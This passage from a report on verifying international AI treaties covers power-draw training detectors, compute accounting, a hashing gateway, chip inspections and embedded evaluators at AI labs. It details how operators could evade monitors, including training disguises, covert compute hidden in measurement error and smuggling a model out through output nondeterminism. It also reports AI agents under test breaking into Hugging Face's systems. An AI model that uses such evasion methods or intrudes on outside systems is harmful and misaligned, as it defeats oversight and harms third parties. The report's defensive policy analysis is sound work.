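| Cameras and seals | whether registered chips and cables are still in place | layout, equipment and staff | routine in nuclear plants, untested for an AI agreement |

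Cameras would be the easiest sensors to adopt. Seals on the server racks and a camera aimed at the loading dock could support a chip registry, because monitors would know if someone had removed a rack of registered chips. But the footage would show almost nothing about what the chips were computing, since a rack looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

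### Recognizing training from power use

A chip's power draw changes with the work it does. To train a model, chips repeatedly process a batch of data, calculate how each of the model's parameters should change, and update the parameters. When they run a finished model, which is called inference, they skip the last two steps.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other states of the chip, including idling. Software trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models excluded from its training data. The update step was the strongest sign of training.

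Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the other, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98 percent. Because they added the rule to catch that disguise, it may work less well against new ones. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator that escaped detection would still need more chips or more time.

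A monitor that learns from examples of cheating will always have gaps, because someone can invent a new disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on the declared work, inference and idling, and had it flag everything else. On the test day, the chip switched from inference to training and back 188 times, training for between five seconds and four minutes each time. The monitor detected every training episode, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

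One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large site would need a way to combine readings from many chips before anyone investigated.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip idled. Inspectors would notice this and correct it. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model while the monitors make their recordings, because the software can learn to treat training as normal and then miss hidden training without raising any alarms. Inspectors can run some known training to check that the monitor reacts, although this test did not expose every kind of corruption. The experiment used a single chip and a model of only 168 million parameters, and it did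 not include an operator who adapted to the detector.

Both trials used an H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so they provide little evidence about other chips. The probe was also next to the chip in both trials. Rival states would more likely agree to a slower meter on the supply to a rack or a whole building, where the signals from many chips mix.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether such a meter could detect AI training. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency fails. Their method tracks the drifting rhythm instead. When the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96 percent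 of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take only two readings a second.

Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. It could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of training runs that used it, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

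These power data came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research on power grids, but they had to build their own model of inference and choose how much its power would fluctuate. Real inference may look more like training than the simulated version does. The method also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, so a scientific simulation on the same chips could trigger it.

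### Compute accounting

Even if the monitors can recognize training, they may still need to know how much took place. Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a group of chips add up to all the work the chips did. To do this, the monitors estimate how much work the chips could have done and subtract what the operator has declared.

Suppose a registered data center ran 10,000 H100s throughout March. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of that maximum they reach is called utilization, and the monitors in this example expect it to be 40 percent.

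| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 31 days × 24 hours | 744 hours |
| Theoretical maximum | 10,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 744 hours × 3,600 seconds | 2.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Expected work | 40% of the maximum | 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Declared work | from the operator's report | 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Unexplained remainder | expected minus declared | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

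The remainder slightly exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for a training run. This suggests a violation, but the result depends heavily on the 40 percent utilization figure. If the true utilization was 36 percent, the remainder almost disappears. If it was 44 percent, the remainder is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit. Each percentage point changes the remainder by 2.65 × 10²³ FLOP, so the monitors have to know the utilization to within about four points to tell an honest site from one that hid a forbidden run.

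At a site with 100,000 chips, one percentage point over the month would be enough compute for more than two and a half forbidden runs. A much higher limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, would remove the problem at the smaller site, which could not reach that total in a month even if every chip ran at full speed.

Monitors need to estimate the best utilization that an operator could have achieved. Records of past utilization would not be enough, because an operator that wants to hide work has a reason to claim that its declared jobs ran inefficiently. Suppose it reports that a job needed the whole month at 36 percent utilization when good engineers could have run it at 44 percent. The job is real, and rerunning part of it would confirm the result, but the chips could have finished it sooner and spent the remaining time on undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization,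 and the power draw that should go with it, among the open research problems.

One might hope that a power meter would settle the matter, since every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea with the following energy balance:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

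The meter measures only the total energy used. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the energy per 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Monitors have to accept a reading that fits the upper figure, because an honest operator's work could have produced it. An operator whose declared work needed less energy can use the difference for hidden work.

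Hidden work also needs spare time on the chip. The calculated worst case occurs when the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The other 58 percent, used with a number format that runs twice as fast, allows hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. This upper bound assumes that everything favors the cheater at once, and real schedules may never reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy, and the dishonest one hid work equal to as much as 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

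If the monitors rerun the declared work on similar hardware and measure its energy, the upper bound of the range falls to 0.34, but only if they know the clock speed and voltage at which the operator's chip ran. No deployable method would give them that information, and without it the bound stays near 1. If they could also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads measured in the study, and that the chip never cooled down fully, the bound would be 0.059.

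In the March example, 0.059 of the theoretical maximum is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forbidden run would fit within the error even under the most favorable assumptions. This extrapolation is rough. The measurements came from a counter inside the chip, and an outside meter would also record power used for cooling and power conversion, which adds uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound to whole facilities, where an operator could also choose how to spread its work over many chips. On the present evidence, power meters are more useful for detecting training than for measuring how much took place.

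### Taps on network cables

A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so taps inside a cluster could show in detail what it was computing. Baker and colleagues think both sides could vet such devices and attach them to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip. They say that using this traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only the claimed workload is an open problem.

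Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the link between the data center and the outside world instead. Their design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute the code again, but nobody can work backward from the code to the data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different code. The system would work as follows:

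1. All traffic in and out of the data center passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a secret message and sends the packets on at fixed times.
2. The gateway computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the monitors. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
3. The operator keeps the contents, including customers' questions and the model's answers.
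4. Later, the monitors pick some hashes at random. The operator delivers the matching contents to a secure computing facility, which reruns the work and checks that the result produces the same hash.

The monitors would need to check only a sample of the records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that is false. The arrangement also improves on the one in Iran, where Iran kept the recordings and the agency had nothing to compare them with. An operator could still refuse to hand over its records, but it could not rewrite them without changing the hashes.

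Rival states would struggle to agree on a chip that both trust, because someone in the supply chain could have hidden a back door in it. The gateway therefore contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side supplies some of the components and checks the other's. Optical splitters, simple glass parts without electronics, give each side a copy of the light signal. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose the result.

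However, the design assumes that the gateway is the only way data can leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to ensure that there are no unmonitored cables or radio transmitters. They also do not design the secure facility that the reruns require.

The gateway exists only as a simulation written in Python, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Dedicated hardware would be far faster, and commercial devices already perform several of the individual tasks at such speeds, but nobody has tested them together.

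Storage should not be an obstacle. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the monitors would store at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of contents. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. Better data handling could reduce these amounts by orders of magnitude.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Running the same model twice on the same question can give slightly different text because of tiny rounding differences in the chips. A checker that tolerates these differences leaves room for a hidden message, estimated at 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a site with 200,000 busy chips could send out about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable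 would fix this, and some inference software already does so when the hardware and settings stay the same.

If the gateway hashed every token separately, the monitors could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use them to read the answers. Hashing longer stretches of text prevents this breach of privacy.

A more basic limit is that the gateway makes it harder to get the results of hidden computing out, but does not prevent the computing itself. This protection matters most when the result is a large model that the operator wants to use elsewhere. The gateway is much less of an obstacle to an operator willing to keep the model in the building or send out a short answer from it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest combining the gateway with taps inside the cluster and with compute accounting.

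### Reports from the chips themselves

Chips have built-in counters that track their power use, temperature and activity, which would otherwise have to be inferred from outside sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which software used these counters to detect hidden training with about 98 percent accuracy on average, but caught only 43 percent in the hardest case. However, the operator's own software reads the counters, so an operator could report false figures.

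Confidential computing provides evidence that is harder to fake. A chip with this feature keeps a program and its data encrypted while the program runs, and it can issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Companies already use confidential computing to protect customers' data. Under an agreement, the signed statement could prove that a data center is running the same model that evaluators tested. Some proposals would add a check of the chip's location, mainly to enforce export controls.

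*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting that the research organization FAR.AI hosted with the Center for AI Safety, notes that users must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and how they manage the secret keys. A Chinese data center with Nvidia chips, for example, would have to trust an American company. The monitors would have to worry about the chip's owner, since current versions offer limited protection against physical attacks. Most are also impractical for the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Baker and colleagues add that insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced, which would take longer than fitting a meter.

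Workshop participants presented other ways to check an operator's claims. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University showed a prototype that checks a model's work by rerunning it, allowing for small differences between runs. Mauricio Baker proposed testing the chips' memory. Monitors could fill the memory with random data and ask for parts of it back. A chip that had kept a hidden model there would not have room for all the data. The test would not require new hardware in the data center. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the approaches discussed were not ready for large-scale use.

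### Sites without sensors

Sensors at declared sites can't take readings at an undeclared one, but they can make a hidden cluster harder to equip. Seals and cameras would make it hard for a party to take chips from declared sites, so it would have to obtain unregistered ones. But if monitoring slows operators' work, for example by limiting them to software that produces exactly repeatable results, it also gives them a reason to look for unregistered chips. A cheap power meter would create less of this pressure than requiring every workload to be repeatable, though it would also give monitors less information.

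## On-site inspections

An inspector can ask to see the next room, or open a server and compare a chip's serial number with the register, while a sensor only repeats the same measurement in the same place. Inspections are also more intrusive for the host, which can't fully control what a trained visitor notices. Negotiators therefore bargain over who may trigger a visit, how much warning the host gets and where the inspectors may go.

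| Kind of inspection | Who triggers it | Notice | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (New START) | either party, within a yearly quota | 32 hours before arrival in the country | declared bases and other declared facilities |
| Resident (INF Treaty) | nobody, because inspectors live at the site | none | the gates and outer fence of one named factory |
| Special (IAEA) | the agency, if a state's information is inadequate | settled in consultation with the state | places beyond those open to routine inspection |
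| Complementary access (IAEA) | the agency, to resolve a question or look for undeclared work | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit already under way | any building on a nuclear site, and some other places |
| Challenge (Chemical Weapons Convention) | any other member state | 12 hours before arrival in the country | any place in the accused state |

### Quotas and factory gates

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under agreed procedures and quotas. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places that held only undeployed ones. The visiting team announced its visit but named the base only after landing, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there. At a missile base, the commander told the team how many warheads each missile carried. The team picked one missile, and the crew uncovered its front end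 so that the inspectors could count its warheads.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) see these visits as a precedent for data center inspections. The visits were few, highly structured and focused on counting particular hardware.

Resident inspectors stay at a site permanently. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, under the INF Treaty, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a Hercules plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Every vehicle large enough to carry a missile had to stop at the gate, where the Americans could measure the load. Eight times a year, they could also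 have a missile canister opened and look inside. In March 1990, several missiles left the plant unscanned while the two governments argued over how to operate an American X-ray machine at the gate.

Watching the gate would suit a chip factory, because chips are shipped out in boxes. It would reveal little about a data center, which sends its output over a cable. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

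### Visits on suspicion

The IAEA can call for a special inspection when it decides that a state has not given it enough information to do its job. It has rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992, after its revolution, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

Since 1997 the agency has also had a less confrontational tool, complementary access, which it can use without accusing anyone. States that accept an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, let the agency's inspectors visit places outside the routine ones. The agency can use this access to check that a nuclear site contains nothing undeclared, or because two of a state's own statements conflict. It may not use it to check everything systematically.

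In a challenge inspection, one state openly accuses another. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of 51 council members voted for it. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, but they have only held exercises because the treaty is not in force.

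No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although governments have accused Syria, Russia and others of violating it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not invoke such inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it can't be the whole explanation, since nobody has challenged a state without a patron either.

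An accusation can also strengthen the accused if inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government is 60 percent sure that a site is breaking the rules, and that inspectors would find proof at a guilty site only 40 percent of the time, because the host can clean up first. The chance that they find nothing is 76 percent. If that happened, the chance of guilt would fall only to 47 percent (0.36 / 0.76), so the accuser would still have good reason for suspicion, but other governments would see a failed accusation.

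The request may also expose a spy or a satellite's abilities, since the accuser must say where to look and why. The accused can respond with a challenge of its own. Governments have preferred quieter options, such as requesting clarification or sending a mission that the suspected state agrees to host. The United States has another reason not to issue a challenge, because the US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The right to challenge may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

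Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically. This would remove the diplomatic obstacle of a state having to make an accusation. But unless the false alarm rate were very low, it would also send inspectors to many honest sites, and hosts might then start to resist all inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would be too slow for AI. The host may get 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and they may then wait up to 108 hours to enter the disputed area, which gives the host up to five days in total. By the MIRI draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about 28 hours. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the area. This would make it harder to drive servers away, but the host could still erase their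 drives.

### Managed access

Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors settle a question while the host protects unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention. It may open only some of the rooms, if the inspectors choose them at random. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is irrelevant.

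New START inspections used a simple method to protect secrets: the inspected country could cover each warhead before inspectors saw it, so they could count the warheads but not study their shape. This worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, which inspectors could check without seeing the secret design.

A data center could do the same for chips by covering the network equipment and letting inspectors open any server they pick. This is harder for a record of a training run, because the amount of computation used is what the agreement limits and also something a rival company would like to know. The host could let a trusted machine read the record and report only whether the run stayed under the limit, but that would require the secure facility that nobody has yet designed.

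### Environmental sampling

IAEA inspectors can sometimes find out what a building was used for after the equipment has gone. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which look for uranium and plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Handling uranium almost always leaves some behind. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in each particle shows how enriched the uranium is, and the decay products in plutonium particles can show roughly when the plutonium was separated from spent fuel.

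In early 2003 the agency asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts but denied having enriched any uranium. Iran did not allow the sampling until August, and by then it had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there.

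Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and the agency later found that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the particles. So although sampling disproved Iran's declaration, it did not by itself show that Iran had made weapons-grade uranium.

Computation leaves no comparable residue. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, and an operator can overwrite or destroy storage drives. An inspector who arrives after a training run therefore depends on records made during the run that the host could not alter, such as signed meter readings or hashes from a network gateway.

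### Inspecting a data center

According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors at a declared data center could compare its chips with the register, check that the chips are approved models and that their total speed stays below the limit, look for signs of tampering, and read the logs of what the chips have done. At an AI company's offices, they could also review code and interview staff.

Inspectors cannot rely on a chip's label to identify it, because labels can be forged. Many recent AI chips contain a secret key from the factory and can use it to sign a random number that the inspector supplies, which an imitation without the key could not do. The inspectors would also need to open the server to confirm that the signature came from the chip in front of them and not from one elsewhere on the network. To detect tampering, they could compare the circuit board with a reference sample, check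 any seals, and test whether the chip's built-in software is the approved version.

They can't do this for 100,000 chips in a few days, but a random sample may be enough. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or swapped and inspectors check *n* chips at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 1 percent missing or swapped and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. One percent of this site is 1,000 chips, the size at which, in the MIRI draft's estimates, it becomes unclear whether anyone would find a hidden cluster. Smaller thefts require much larger samples. (The formula is slightly off for the larger samples, since inspectors don't check the same chip twice, and the table corrects for this.)

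| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance | Time the missing chips need for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | about 12 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 4 months |
| 17 | about 16,200 | almost 2 years |

The last row is the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under the MIRI draft. If each server holds eight chips, checking 16,200 chips at random would mean opening about three quarters of the building's 12,500 servers, which would amount to a full inventory.

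The 95 percent figure also assumes that the inspectors choose chips at random. If they saved time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, they would still check about 300 chips, but their chance of noticing that the host had removed whole servers would be only 32 percent. The host must also be unable to move chips from one hall to the next ahead of the inspectors, which is why New START stopped all movement at the base. Finally, the figure assumes that each check works. If a good counterfeit passes half the time, the chance of detecting swapped chips falls from 95 percent to 78 percent.

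Honest operators will have missing chips too. If 0.5 percent of a site's chips are away for repair, a sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, so inspectors who treated every absence as a violation would accuse most honest operators. The register has to list chips under repair, and inspectors have to be able to see them at the workshop.

Even a perfect count of the chips does not show what they were used for. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could detect forbidden training only if the chips themselves kept activity logs, and they name falsified logs as an obvious way to cheat.

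Genuine logs can also overwhelm the people who read them. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from another nonprofit spent six days in all at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. OpenAI had already acknowledged this incident, so inspectors looking for a run that the host had tried to hide would have a harder job.

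Like the sensors, an inspection reveals nothing about a second building beyond whether its chips came from the inspected site.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have refused inspections for fear of espionage even when they wanted the agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for twenty inspections a year, then lowered its request to seven. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. He believed an American negotiator had hinted that about three would be enough, but the negotiator denied it.

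Suppose that 100 tremors a year remained unexplained and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked their sites at random, three visits would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits would have a 53 percent chance. Even seven visits would not reliably find one. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the figures of three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and that no seismologist had produced either.

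The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They later carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

The War on the Rocks article applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the other country has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also show how fast that country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organizes training. A visit to a nuclear missile silo reveals little about the rest of the economy because silos are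 separate from civilian industry, whereas a data center may serve hospitals, intelligence analysts and a weapons program on the same day.

The article accepts the argument that better technology lets states see more while intruding less, but considers it incomplete. Software that recognizes a forbidden run in the data can also reveal other information, such as the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a government combines the data with satellite images and hiring records. A host also has to consider what better software might extract in five years from data the other side has kept.

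The article proposes a design requirement it calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the fact that matters for compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The covers used on warheads under New START met this requirement. The article describes it as conjecture whether any system for monitoring AI could meet it against a determined state.

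I think the objection is strongest against reading code and detailed logs, and much weaker against counting chips. A count reveals the size of a site, which a rival may already know roughly from satellites, and governments have disclosed similar facts about their nuclear forces. An agreement could begin with counts and add log inspections once the technology is ready, though until then inspectors would know less about what the chips do. Even if inspectors only counted chips, a state that expects its head start to become a lasting lead may see little reason to let them in.

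### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues held a two-day workshop in April 2026 to look for patterns in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The database, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, separates mechanisms in which states inspect each other from those that use inspectors from an existing organization or one set up under the treaty.

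In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and institutional inspectors appeared in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, institutional inspectors appeared in 47.4 percent of cases. Two governments can arrange mutual visits, but a hundred would need thousands of separate arrangements. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

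With only 99 mechanisms in total, 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones is at most a handful, and one or two more would considerably change the tenfold difference. The best-known bilateral treaties also involved the same two governments, which had their own satellites and large staffs of weapons experts. The data show which kind of inspection negotiators chose, not which kind caught more cheating. Still, they suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China could work with mutual inspections, and that one with many members would probably need an agency.

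An AI inspection agency would struggle to hire experts. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control agencies have usually recruited from fields with fewer private employers. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, so it loses their expertise.

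Paying inspectors would not be a serious obstacle for governments. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 3 percent of the price of the chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s. A bigger difficulty is that an engineer who has inspected one company might next work for its competitor. Technicians can count chips and check seals, but the agency would need AI researchers to judge whether code breaks the rules. Chemical inspectors who test for sarin don't have to make a similar judgment, because sarin has no civilian use.

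The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an agency inspecting AI would have to keep rewriting its procedures. If every change needed the consent of all parties, a state that wanted weaker inspections could delay the updates.

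### Evaluators inside AI companies

No agreement between states currently provides for inspections of AI data centers. The closest equivalents are government powers to examine companies. The European Commission has been able to enforce its power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, but that power does not include visits to data centers. California's SB 53 does not require outside audits, but the state can sue a company, and a lawsuit can force the company to hand over documents. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control over AI agents.

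The most intrusive access so far is voluntary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could follow a model through training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what they may see or how they should report.

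On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members, office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

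According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers, METR works at Anthropic because the company invited it.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic show what inside access can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can test the reasoning in a report but not the facts behind it. For the other review, METR received internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

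According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, which a reader of the public report alone could not have checked.

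Readers can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He added that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

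OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and linking the work to the White House accord. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will send six people for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to. Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

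The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are brief, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Status in late November 2026 |
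|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | broad risk assessment | begun by October 15 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | review of a report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | under way, Anthropic must approve publication |
| Accenture at Anthropic | testing of models and safeguards | partnership announced, at an early stage |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models could secretly work against their developers | agreement signed |
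| METR at OpenAI | misbehavior in one large training run | agreement signed, with a second study still to be agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | agreement signed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | agreement signed |

The agreements with OpenAI do not show that work has started. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that the start date of Apollo's project was unknown.

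Under an arms control treaty, a host may reject individual inspectors, but it doesn't hire the inspectorate. AI companies, by contrast, choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should serve as its embedded evaluator.

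In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that even independent auditing can work yet, because AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An agreement based on counting chips would avoid much of this difficulty, because an inspector can test a claim such as "This building contains 100,000 registered chips" by opening the machines and checking the chips against a list.

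## Satellites, heat and power data

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, such as radars and listening antennas, which it uses without the observed state's help. The observed state can delay an inspection or switch off a sensor it hosts, but it has much less control over a foreign satellite.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave these means legal protection in 1972, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current building practices, so a factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could keep doing so.

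Later treaties required countries to actively help the other side monitor them. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base for SS-25s. Crews had to move the missiles into the open within six hours of the request and leave them there until twelve hours after it. START I banned most encryption of the data that missiles radio to the ground during test flights, so that the other side could intercept and read it.

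An AI agreement could copy the ban on interference almost word for word. The ban on concealment would need more revision, because chips have always been indoors and the 1972 exception would cover every data center. The agreement could not ban encryption, because banks and hospitals depend on it. Negotiators would probably have to list features that must stay visible, such as outdoor cooling equipment at sites above a set power level.

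### The Krasnoyarsk radar

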